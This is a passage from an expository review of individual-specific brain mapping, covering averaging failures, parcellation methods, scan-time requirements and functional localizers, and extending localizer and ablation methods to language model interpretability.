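### When averages hold up

Whether a feature survives averaging depends mainly on its size relative to how much its position varies. Suppose a region is w millimetres wide and its centre varies between people with a standard deviation of σ. In one dimension, with normally distributed positions, the share of people who have the region at its average centre is

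share = 2Φ(w / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a region 10 mm wide, the share is 95% when σ is 2.5 mm and 38% when σ is 10 mm. Those two values are roughly the alignment errors that Yeo and colleagues quoted for the primary visual cortex and for Broca's area. An average can therefore be trusted for a small region in visual cortex but not for one of the same size in the frontal lobe.

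Averaging is less likely to distort large features than small ones, wherever they are in the brain. Braga and Buckner compared their networks with Yeo's 7-network map and found that their two default networks fell mostly within the group map's single default network. The group map was too coarse to separate the two, but its main divisions were in about the right places.

Some small features survive averaging too. Textbooks show the motor cortex as a continuous map of the body, running from the foot at the top of the brain down to the face at the side. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, found that three other regions interrupt this map, between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. These regions correlate strongly with one another and with the cingulo-opercular network. They aren't tied to one body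 part, and they are more active when a person plans to move the hands and feet than during the movement itself. Gordon and colleagues named them the somato-cognitive action network, and found the pattern in every adult with many hours of scans.

The pattern was also present in group averages of between 120 and 4,000 people, but it was fainter, and researchers had to discard all but the strongest correlations to see it clearly. Neuroscientists recognised it in the averages only after they had seen it in individuals.

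A follow-up suggests that group-level locations are good enough for some questions about this network. In *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, Sadiq and Waugh (2026) studied 701 people from the Human Connectome Project, using the locations from the 2023 work instead of mapping each person. The network responded 3.4 times as strongly during the cue that told people which body part to move as during the movement itself.

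However, fixed locations may have distorted the details. The network responded about four times as strongly to tongue movements as to hand movements. The neighbouring face area has by far the strongest response to tongue movements, so if the fixed regions included a little of it in some people, this would explain part of the difference.

Researchers have gone back to individual maps for treatment. *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised comparison in which people with Parkinson's disease received magnetic stimulation at individually located targets, either in this network or in an area for a specific body part. The improvement in overall motor scores depended on the target. The comparison did not establish whether the treatment helps with freezing while walking.

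### Averaging mechanisms

Averaging can also fail when applied to the settings of a mechanism rather than locations on a map. A neuron's firing pattern depends on the maximum conductance of each type of ion channel, which determines how much current that type can carry. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, simulated 2,000 neurons with randomly chosen conductances for five types of channel. Of these, 164 fired in slow bursts with one spike each, but a neuron simulated with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

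A neuron needs enough sodium current to fire a second spike and enough potassium current to reset after the first. A neuron that fires only one spike has too little of at least one of these currents. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis, so their mean falls in the empty space between the arms.

Two of the simulated neurons show how this happens. One had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and the other had 50 and 100. Their averages are 225 and 60, which are both fairly high. A third simulated neuron had almost exactly those two values and fired more than one spike per burst, though its other channels were also set differently.

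The mean of points in a region is certain to lie inside it only if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. An L-shaped region is not convex. When Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the mean, only 28% were one-spike neurons. The problem was visible only when they plotted each neuron's sodium and potassium conductances together, because neither conductance fell into two separate groups when plotted alone. Averaging worked well for neurons with two or more spikes per burst, so the failure depends on the type of neuron. Averaging the weights of separately trained AI models carries the same risk, with the added problem that their units don't correspond.

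These were simulations, but real neurons vary by similar amounts. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs and found that they varied roughly three- to fourfold. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports two- to sixfold ranges in similar later measurements. Marder, who worked on the 2002 study, accepts that means often describe individuals, but considers averaging riskiest when a sample mixes distinct groups. For example, an average fMRI map may show two active areas because some people use one and the rest use the other.

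Whole circuits can vary in the same way. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the small circuit that produces a three-part rhythm in the nervous system of a lobster's stomach. They combined five or six versions of each of three model cells with five or six strengths for each of seven synapses, which made 20,250,000 circuits. They compared each circuit's rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In about 20% of the circuits, the cells fired in the right order, and 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 measures.

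The circuits that passed had very little else in common. They included every possible combination of the model cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength tested. The seventh was weak in nearly all of them, as it is in real lobsters. Its average strength would be informative, but we would learn little from the averages of the other six about how any particular circuit works. Prinz and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit built from the averages would produce the rhythm, and the result for single neurons is a reason not to assume it would.

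Matching rhythms can also conceal differences that matter when conditions change. Marder describes experiments on crabs, which have a similar circuit. Their rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C, even though the underlying conductances differ from animal to animal. With further heating, the rhythm breaks down in a different way in each animal.

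## How is one person's brain mapped, and how much data does it take?

Most methods of individual-specific parcellation start from a group atlas and adjust it to fit the person's own data. This deals with two problems that would arise from running Yeo's clustering on that person's scans alone. Connectivity profiles from a short scan are noisy, so many locations would be assigned to the wrong cluster. The clusters would also have no labels to match them across people.

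*Individual brain parcellation* (Li, Yu and Cui, 2024) reviews about 30 methods for dividing one person's brain into regions. Researchers usually want the locations within a region to behave alike, and most also want every region to have a counterpart in other people. These aims conflict because the map has to follow the person's own data more closely to make regions more uniform, but stay closer to the group map to keep the counterparts.

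### Adjusting the atlas round by round

One influential method, which appeared in 2015, starts from an atlas of 18 networks based on Yeo's 1,000 people. It has four steps:

1. Lay the atlas over the person's cortex and average the fMRI signal within each network. This gives 18 reference signals.
2. Correlate the signal at each location with all 18 reference signals, and move the location to the network with the highest correlation. Divide the highest correlation by the second highest to get a confidence value. For example, a location that correlates at 0.8 with one network and 0.4 with the next has a confidence of 2.
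3. Within each network, average the signals of all locations whose confidence is above a threshold such as 1.1. Blend this "core signal" with the network's reference signal from step 1 to get a new reference signal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nearly all locations (say 98%) stay in the same network from one round to the next.

In outline, the blend for network k is

new reference_k = (w_k × core_k + atlas reference_k) / (w_k + 1)

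The weight w_k is larger where earlier studies found big differences between people, where the scanner's signal is clean, and in later rounds. The atlas therefore has more influence where it is likely to be right. In practice, locations in the visual and movement areas mostly keep their original networks, and most changes are in association cortex.

Before the first round everyone has the same map, so the maps from any two scans agree perfectly, whether the scans come from one person or two. Both kinds of agreement fall over the next few rounds and then level off. In 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, 82.4% of locations ended up in the same network when the same person was scanned on two different days, compared with 60.5% for two different people. Reproducibility alone is a poor test of an individual map, since an unmodified atlas would score 100%. A good map should also differ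 more between people than between one person's sessions.

Some people's brain maps differ as much from day to day as maps of two different people do. In a group of 23 people with five sessions each, agreement averaged 83% between maps of the same person and 67% between maps of different people. For the least consistent person, agreement between sessions was only 65%.

### A check against electrical stimulation

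No one has a correct map of all the networks in a living brain, but surgeons can locate some regions directly. They pass a current between electrodes on the brain's surface and note whether it affects the patient's hand or tongue. The study that introduced the iterative method compared the method's maps with stimulation results from eight surgical patients.

The researchers scored each map by the area under its curve of hits against false alarms, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen site inside the true region ranks above one outside it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The individual maps scored 0.91 and the group atlas 0.78. An ordinary activation map, made from the same scans, taken while patients moved their hands and tongues, scored 0.76, or 0.78 after the researchers excluded activity outside the movement and touch areas. Six patients also had resting-state scans,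 and maps from these scored 0.89, which was not significantly different from 0.91.

This is good evidence that the method can locate the hand and tongue areas, although eight patients is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence about language and frontal networks. Movement areas vary relatively little from person to person, which makes them easier to locate and means an individual map is least needed there.

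### A group map as a prior

The iterative method sets its weights by rules that its developers chose. *Spatial Topography of Individual-Specific Cortical Networks Predicts Human Cognition, Personality and Emotion* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the weights from data. In this model, each network has a typical connectivity profile for the group, each person's profile deviates from the group's, and each session's profile deviates from the person's.

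Leaving out a term that encourages neighbouring locations to share a label, the score for putting location n in network l after T sessions is

score_l(n) = log Θ_l(n) + κ Σ_t ⟨X_t(n), μ_l,t⟩

Θ_l(n) is the group prior, the probability of finding network l at location n in the people used to train the model. X_t(n) is the location's connectivity profile in session t, and μ_l,t is the person's typical profile for network l in that session. The angle brackets measure how similar the two profiles are, and κ sets the weight given to that similarity. The model assigns the location to the network with the highest score. The sum includes the prior only once but gains a term with each session, so the prior has less influence as data accumulate.

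Suppose 80% of people have network A at some location and 20% have network B. A starts with an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If each session of a new person's data adds 0.5 in favour of B, the location stays in A after two sessions and switches to B after three. If only 1% of people have B there, the switch takes ten sessions. Detecting an unusual feature therefore takes much more data than detecting a common one, so a map from a short scan is likely to miss the features that make a person unusual.

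The group also influences the person's profile for each network:

μ_l ∝ σ_l Σ_t μ_l,t + ε_l μ_l,group

Here σ_l is large if a person's profile barely changes between sessions, and ε_l is large if people resemble one another. Kong and colleagues found that networks for movement and the senses vary little between people but a lot between one person's sessions, while association networks show the opposite pattern. The model therefore relies more on the group in motor cortex and more on the individual in, for example, the default network. A method that doesn't separate the two kinds of variation could treat an unusual result from one session as a stable feature of that person's brain.

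To test the Bayesian model, Kong and colleagues trained it on one dataset and applied it to 30 people from another, who each had ten 10-minute scans over a month. They mapped each person from one scan, then used the other nine to check how strongly the signals within each network correlated. This measure of uniformity was 16.6% higher with the model than with the group atlas, and 4.2% higher than with the iterative method. With one scan, the model did as well as the iterative method and another leading method did with five.

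The gain was much smaller for task data. In 596 people from the Human Connectome Project, activity within each network was only 0.63% more uniform with individual maps, based on about 15 minutes of rest, than with the group atlas. Two of the three other individual methods did about as well as the atlas or slightly worse. So an individual map isn't always better than a group atlas. Ladwig and colleagues did find that task activity followed individual borders more closely than group borders, but they had at least 100 minutes of data for each person's map.

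Kong and colleagues also tested whether people with similar network layouts behave alike, and found only a weak relationship. Across 58 measures of cognition, personality and emotion, predictions based on layout correlated with the real scores at 0.08 on average, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance. The highest correlation they highlight among the cognitive measures was 0.29, for reading aloud. Layout predicted behaviour better than network size did, and about as well as connection strength had in earlier work.

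In *Individual-Specific Areal-Level Parcellations Improve Functional Connectivity Prediction of Behavior* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the same group extended the model from 17 networks to 400 smaller regions. A single area should stay in one place, whereas a network can spread across the whole cortex, so the researchers added another prior to keep each region compact. One version of the model required every region to be a single piece, and two others allowed separate pieces close together. With 10 minutes of data, the extended model fitted new scans of the same people better than other methods did with 150 minutes.

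The version that constrained each area to a single piece gave the most uniform signals at rest and during tasks, but it can't correctly represent area 55b in the minority of people who have it in two pieces.

### How many minutes are enough?

The Midnight Scan Club, whose data Gordon and Nelson used, was designed to collect far more data per person than a normal study. *Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state* reports that ten adults aged 24 to 34 came in on 12 separate days, always at midnight. Two sessions were for anatomical scans, and the other ten each included 30 minutes of rest, during which the volunteers looked at a white cross on a black background. This gave each person 300 minutes of rest data, compared with 6 or 12 minutes in Yeo's study.

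One volunteer moved too much and reported falling asleep, so Kong and colleagues used only the other nine. The volunteers weren't typical of the population. They had an average of 20.7 years of education, according to *The individuality of single-frame functional brain connectivity*.

With this much data, a researcher can set aside half of a person's sessions as a reference and see how closely maps from 5, 10 or 20 minutes of the other half agree with it. Reliability rises quickly at first and then more slowly. A standard formula for averaging repeated measurements shows why. If one scan has reliability R, then k scans of the same length have

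R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If 10 minutes of scanning gave a reliability of 0.5, for example, 20 minutes would give 0.67, 40 minutes 0.80, 60 minutes 0.86 and 300 minutes 0.97. The formula assumes that each scan adds independent information about a quantity that doesn't change. But successive fMRI readings resemble one another, and people get tired, so extra minutes in one long session may help less than the formula predicts.

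Spreading the data over many days works only if a person's networks stay much the same. Gratton and colleagues used the Midnight Scan Club data to separate the effects of group, person, session and task. They computed a set of correlations between regions for each combination of person, session and task, then compared the sets in pairs. The similarity between sets from different people doing different tasks on different days measures how much all brains share. If sets from one person are more alike than that, the extra similarity comes from the person. They isolated the effects of session and task in the same way.

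Brain networks depended mostly on stable features of the group and the person, and only modestly on session and task. It is therefore reasonable to pool sessions and to use task scans to map networks. The iterative method gave consistent results: its maps from task scans overlapped with the same people's resting maps by 81.7%, about as much as maps from two resting sessions overlapped with each other.

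The scan time needed to map one person's brain depends largely on how much the method relies on group data. *Size and Topography of the Brain's Functional Networks with Psychotic Experiences* cites earlier findings that precise individual mapping takes at least 40 to 60 minutes of resting-state data, and that about 20 minutes is sometimes enough if slightly less precision is acceptable. Few large studies collect that much, though the Human Connectome Project does, with four runs of about 15 minutes each.

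Much less scan time can be enough when a template guides the analysis. *Reliability and clinical utility of spatially constrained estimates of intrinsic functional networks* found that 5 minutes were enough to estimate the connectivity between networks, and 7 minutes to estimate their layout. But the study compared these estimates with ones from a full 14-minute scan, which is itself too short to give a precise individual map. The template also makes all the estimates more alike, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right for that person.

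The cerebellum, a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, provides a more direct comparison of group and individual data. Nettekoven and colleagues combined their cerebellar atlas with individual scans using Bayes' rule:

p(map | data) ∝ p(data | map) × p(map)

The group atlas supplies p(map), the probability of each region at each location before the person is scanned. The other factor, p(data | map), measures how well a map explains the person's scans. Nettekoven and colleagues mapped the brains of 24 people using 10 to 160 minutes of task data. They then tested how well each map predicted the borders between regions and the responses within them on a second set of 17 tasks, nine of them new.

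Maps based only on a person's own data needed 20 minutes of scanning to do as well as the group atlas and 40 minutes to do significantly better. With less than 20 minutes, the atlas alone is a better choice than the individual scan alone. With 20 minutes, combining the two was better than using either alone, and the atlas still improved the maps at 160 minutes. These figures come from task scans of the cerebellum, where regions are small and close together, and may not carry over to resting scans of the cortex. They cast doubt on the common practice of locating regions with a 10-minute task and no group information, at least in the cerebellum.

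Individual data helped most in regions that vary from person to person. In the cerebellum, the regions for hand and eye movements were similar across people, while those for social and language tasks varied widely, especially where they border regions for demanding tasks. A study of hand movements could reasonably rely on the atlas, but a study of language should scan each person for longer.

### When a borrowed label doesn't fit

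The iterative and Bayesian methods both take their labels from the group, which makes the resulting maps comparable. But they assign every location to one of the atlas's networks, even if the best match is poor. Kong and colleagues found all 17 networks in everyone they mapped. This is only weak evidence that everyone has the same 17, because the model could not add an eighteenth and its prior favoured finding each network in its usual place.

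The labels do allow for some differences between people, because a network can gain, lose or merge patches and still keep its name. In Kong and colleagues' maps, one of the default networks has a patch on the side of the temporal lobe in some people but not in others. Two frontal patches of a control network are separate in most people but joined in some.

The iterative method fails when a whole network is missing or has changed its function. In one of the eight surgical patients, disease had damaged brain tissue and the tongue area had reorganised. The method still applied its standard set of networks and wrongly extended the hand network into the lower part of the touch cortex.

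The method's confidence value may not catch this kind of error because it is a ratio. A location that correlates at 0.10 with one network and 0.05 with the next gets a confidence of 2, the same as one that correlates at 0.8 and 0.4. To detect missing networks, a researcher also needs to set a minimum correlation and leave locations below it unlabelled. The same applies to an interpretability researcher who names the attention heads in a new language model after their closest matches in a familiar one, because every head has a closest match, whether or not the two do the same job.

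Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*, allowed regions to be missing from some people's maps. They used the iterative method to map 677 people, split each person's networks into separate patches, and looked for counterparts to 116 regions in the group atlas. They found 92 of the regions in everyone, covering about 86% of the cortex. The other 24 were mostly small, and the researchers could not tell whether the method had missed them or some people lacked them.

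In samples of 20 to 50 people, the researchers detected more of the regions that respond to a task with the 92 matched regions than with atlas regions. Connectivity between the matched regions also predicted reasoning test scores better, with a correlation of 0.30 between predicted and actual scores, compared with 0.21 for the same regions in the atlas. However, an analysis limited to the matched regions leaves out 14% of the cortex, possibly including some of the places where people differ most.

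Another remedy is to let the number of networks vary. One test of the iterative method started with 25 networks and merged any whose signals correlated above 0.5. One person ended up with 19, and the map was similar on two different days. A researcher can also drop the atlas and draw borders wherever the individual's connectivity changes sharply. As Li, Yu and Cui point out, the resulting regions can be reproducible and match the person's task responses, but they may not have counterparts in other people.

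Without an atlas, the researcher needs more data, because no prior compensates for noise, and has to match regions between people afterwards. Matching by position can fail when a region is in a different place, like the one in Nelson's parietal cortex, and matching by connectivity can fail when a region is in the usual place but has different connections. If the two criteria disagree, longer scans can show that the difference is real, but the researcher still has to decide what should count as the same region.

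## Can one short test find the same functional units in every brain, and in every language model?

A functional localizer is a short test used to decide in advance which regions in different people count as the same. The researcher chooses two conditions that are as similar as possible, except that the first uses the ability being studied, and defines the region as whatever responds more strongly to that condition. For example, comparing responses to pictures of faces and of other objects identifies the regions that respond more strongly to faces. The procedure doesn't require brain tissue, so AI researchers have started to use it on language models too.

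### Finding one person's language regions

The language localizer compares sentences with lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "prell" and "villpa". People recognise letters and sound out syllables in both conditions, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) used the standard version, in which people silently read 12 words or nonwords, one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. Each person does two runs of just under six minutes.

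The researcher then computes each voxel's t-value, which is the difference between its average responses to the two conditions divided by the standard error of that difference. The person's language regions are the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values within each of the broad search areas, which are based on 220 earlier participants. Neuroscientists call this approach group-constrained and subject-specific because the group data determine where to look and the person's own data determine which voxels to use.

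The 10% rule selects voxels from every search area, whether or not the person has a language region there, so the researcher has to measure the response of these voxels in data that played no part in choosing them. Suppose a search area contains 1,000 voxels, none of which responds to language. If their t-values are noise that follows a standard normal distribution, the top 100 will average about 1.75 in the original data, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect, and about zero in new data. Researchers therefore choose the voxels from one run and measure them in the other, then swap the runs and average the two results.

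Regions located this way respond more selectively than regions copied from a group map, as Lipkin and colleagues found with their language atlas. Dilution probably explains much of the difference. If 60 of the 100 voxels in a group region belong to a person's language area and respond with a strength of 2, while the other 40 don't respond, the region's average is only 1.2. In Broca's area, the other 40 might belong to a neighbouring region that responds to mental effort, which would distort the pattern of the average response as well as its size.

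Once researchers have located a region, they can ask new questions about it. Mollica and colleagues tested whether the language regions depend on correct word order by swapping neighbouring words in sentences. Even seven swaps didn't weaken the response. It fell to the level seen for a list of unrelated words only when they moved related words far apart. Using a group region would have made it harder to rule out that neighbouring tissue had blurred the result.

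### Three and a half minutes

The main practical complaint about localizers is the scanning time they take. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut a run from 5 minutes 58 seconds to 3 minutes 34 seconds by showing each word for only 200 milliseconds. They tested 24 adults on both versions.

Two runs of the standard version selected mostly the same voxels, with an overlap of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.72 for two fast runs and 0.69 for one run of each kind. The difference between the responses to sentences and nonwords was about one and a half times as large in the fast version, because the response to sentences was higher and the response to nonwords was lower. The regions located by the fast version did not respond to a difficult spatial memory task, so they weren't simply responding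 to effort.

A single fast run is enough when the research question concerns a separate task, because that task supplies the independent data. Ten-minute localizers with no group information map the cerebellum poorly, but the language localizer uses group-level search areas and looks for only one strongly responding network. In the comparison of the fast and standard versions, everyone did the standard one first, so practice may have helped with the fast one. The test also suits only fluent readers.

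### The same test on a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the language localizer on 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 nonword lists from the brain studies. For each input they recorded the residual stream after every layer, at the last token. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which gives 131,072 units. They scored each unit with

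t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N)

where m_S and m_N are the average sizes of its activation for sentences and for nonwords, s² is the variance in each condition, and n is the number of inputs. The 1% of units with the highest t-values formed the model's "language network". The researchers used no search areas, so the selected units could be in any layer.

In ten of the models, they then set these units to zero and measured performance on three benchmarks of grammar and general language understanding. The average score fell from 73.3% to 44.8%, but only to 70.9% when they zeroed the same number of random units. On BLiMP, a benchmark where the model should prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair, several models fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Mistral-7B had to continue "The quick brown fox", it mostly repeated the word "fool". It still completed the phrase correctly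 when random units were zeroed.

The selected units also responded to new material like the brain's language regions. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with English grammar, and least to lists of nonwords. They also responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic and computer code.

This shows that the units matter for language, but they could matter for other tasks too. Damage confined to a person's language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. A language model can't show the same pattern so easily because it receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can no longer understand questions on any subject.

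### Does setting a unit to zero test its function?

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue that the damage might have little to do with language. A unit's activation is seldom zero in normal use, so forcing it to zero can put the model in a state it never encountered in training. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and models depend so heavily on these outliers that storing their values imprecisely can ruin performance. If the localizer selected outliers, zeroing them would wreck the model's language along with all its other abilities.

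The t-value gives some protection against selecting units only because their activations are large. It divides by the standard error, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. But an outlier whose activation differs reliably between sentences and nonwords will still be selected, and zeroing it may harm the model far more than its role in language would explain. Comparing the selected units with random ones does little to rule this out, because if a model has 100 outliers, a random 1% of its units will contain one on average, while the selected 1% could contain dozens.

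Some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' own results suggest that a few units have an outsized effect. Zeroing 46 selected units in Gemma-2B lowered the average score from 69.7% to 45.4%, while zeroing the same fraction in Llama-3.1-8B (163 units) lowered it by less than two points. Zeroing randomly chosen units in Gemma-2B lowered the score by less than one point at 0.5% of units but by more than nine points at 1%, perhaps because some of the larger random sets included vital units.

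In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls with a narrower set of localizers. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. Each pair had a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, as in "the keys are" and "the keys is". For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units that best separated the two kinds of sentence.

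When they ran the selection on two separate halves of the pairs, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon. To test whether outliers caused this agreement, they took only grammatical sentences, arbitrarily labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localizer again. The overlap dropped to about 1%, the level expected by chance. The method therefore doesn't select the same outliers regardless of the contrast, though some units that respond to a real contrast could still be outliers.

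The ablation results are harder to interpret. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using half of the pairs and tested each model on the other half. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. When they instead replaced the activations with average values from grammatical sentences, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so the gap shrank from about six points to two. In five of the seven models, the average values are so close to zero that the two ablations are almost the same test. The change therefore presumably comes from the other two models, Gemma and GPT-2 XL.

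The effect of zeroing the selected units also varied widely across models. It lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek's by only 0.8. The localizer selected units in all seven models, even though those in DeepSeek had almost no effect on the task.

### One language network or many?

The brain's language regions respond to both grammar and word meaning. To see whether language models have a similarly unified system, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between a model's components that can still do a task when all the other connections carry activity from a different input. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", while "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". The researchers give the model the plural phrase and replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from the singular phrase, instead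 of setting it to zero. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas ablation tests only whether parts are necessary.

Hanna and colleagues found circuits in five models for five "formal" tasks, which concern grammar and the forms and meanings of words, and five "functional" tasks, which involve reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation. Each circuit had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured the overlap of two circuits as

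overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional one. If there were a single system for formal tasks, the first figure should have been much higher.

A second measure, which tested each circuit on the other tasks, gave a different result. A circuit scored 1 if it matched the full model and 0 if it did no better than when the substituted input was used throughout. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when one was formal and the other functional. These scores are low, but the formal tasks still clustered together when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them. A few shared connections may account for much of a circuit's performance, and simply counting shared connections would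 not show this.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found little evidence of general grammar units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The main exception was agreement, where one word has to match another, as a verb matches its subject. Two determiner-noun agreement phenomena ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, and different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%. Agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. But units that responded to odd word choices in otherwise grammatical sentences had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, so the agreement units may partly respond to anything unexpected.

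Neither study rules out the broader language network that AlKhamissi and colleagues describe. Both compare nearly identical sentences, so they can't detect any part of the model that responds the same way to both sentences. Sentences differ much more from lists of nonwords, so comparing those can reveal parts that the model uses for all English text. The two studies are still evidence against a single set of units for grammar.

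### Arithmetic and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for abilities other than language. One compares hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, which in people picks out the general-purpose regions that respond to mental effort. The other is for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It compares ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, map or sign.

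The results for arithmetic were much weaker than for language. Across ten models, ablating the arithmetic units lowered the average score on a multiple-choice mathematics test from 37.5% to 34.3%, while ablating random units lowered it to 35.7%. Guessing gives 25%, and Falcon-7B was already at that level before ablation, so ablation couldn't be expected to lower its score.

The researchers expected units for effortful reasoning to matter most on the hardest questions, and reported this pattern in three models. But one of the three, Phi-3.5-Mini, showed the reverse, losing 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest.

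The theory-of-mind results were just as inconsistent. On questions about false beliefs, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 64% without its theory-of-mind units and to 70% without randomly chosen units, as expected if the localizer had found the right units. In Phi-3.5-Mini, both ablations lowered accuracy by exactly the same amount. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 82% to 77% without its theory-of-mind units, but to 47% without randomly chosen ones.

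Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the top 1% of units and compared the harm with that from ablating 15 random sets of units and the 1% with the lowest t-values. On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than ablating the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the units with the lowest t-values did the most harm. Ablating the arithmetic units also reduced theory-of-mind performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

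The units with the lowest t-values are a poor control, however. Jamaa and colleagues treat them as the least active, but t-values can be negative. Under their formula, the units with the lowest values respond more strongly to the control condition, such as easy arithmetic, so it isn't surprising that performance on a mathematics test depends on them. The comparison with random units doesn't have this flaw, and it also didn't show any specific effect of the top units. The study didn't test the language localizer, so it doesn't challenge the main result of the earlier work.

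Ten stories per condition may be too few. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,400 new items, which were generated with GPT-5 and modelled on material from brain-imaging studies. The researchers also improved the method. They selected only units that passed a significance test, up to 1% of all units, and used the units with t-values closest to zero as controls. They gave each model only the tests on which it had already scored above chance.

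Averaged over all models and eight localizers, zeroing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on a log-odds scale. This was only 0.06 more (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11) than the drop from zeroing control units, which barely responded to the contrast. The localizers therefore found units that matter for these tasks, but zeroing the control units lowered scores by most of the same amount. Only three of the eight localizers produced a larger drop than the control, one of them marginally. These three used stories about beliefs or economic games.

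Ablating the units did not clearly lower performance on general language tests, which suggests that the model doesn't need them for everything. But Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested a task that requires tracking where objects are, and ablation affected performance on it about as much as on theory of mind tasks. The units may help the model follow a situation, whether or not it involves anyone's beliefs.

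### What a localizer match means

If a localizer finds a set of units in each of two models, and both sets pass the same tests on new data, the sets match in function, even if their units are in different positions. But this doesn't pair individual units across models, and two sets can pass the same tests while working in different ways.

In brains, the search areas add location as a second criterion, and the nearest equivalent in AI models is the layer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units for subject-verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Relative depth may therefore help match these units across models, but it is a much less precise guide than anatomy.

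Always selecting 1% of units hides any difference in how many units serve a function, as the 10% rule does in brains. The results also depend on what counts as a unit. The localizers described here score individual coordinates of the residual stream, so they could miss a function to which many coordinates each contribute a little.

A drop in performance after ablation has several possible explanations, and each calls for its own control:

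| Other explanation for the drop | Control |
|---|---|
| The units stood out by chance | Select and test on separate data |
| Losing any 1% of units would do this | Ablate many random sets |
| The set includes outliers | Ablate other units with equally large and variable activations |
| Zero is an abnormal value for these units | Substitute activations from other real inputs |
| The model has lost abilities in general | Test unrelated tasks on which it scores well above chance |
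| The two conditions differ in some other way | Repeat the selection with a different contrast for the same ability |

None of the four ablation studies used all of these controls, and none used control units whose activations were similar in size to those of the selected units. Using such units would test the outlier objection most directly.

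## How does hyperalignment put different brains into one shared space?

Hyperalignment matches brains on their responses to thousands of moments of a film, whereas a functional localizer matches them on a single contrast, such as sentences against nonwords. Hyperalignment also doesn't assume that a voxel in one brain has a counterpart in another. Two people may carry the same information in different fine-grained patterns of activity, and averaging their brains location by location blurs both patterns, even when the anatomy lines up well. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) therefore aligned the patterns instead of the anatomy.

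A pattern here is a list of readings, one per voxel, at one moment or for one stimulus. With 500 voxels, each pattern is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a person's responses to a film trace a path through that space. If two people take in the same visual information, their paths should have roughly the same shape, even though the axes represent different voxels in each brain. Hyperalignment rotates one path until it lies as close as possible to the other.

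### Two voxels and three stimuli

Suppose two people each have only two voxels and see three stimuli. Negative numbers are responses below baseline.

| Stimulus | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

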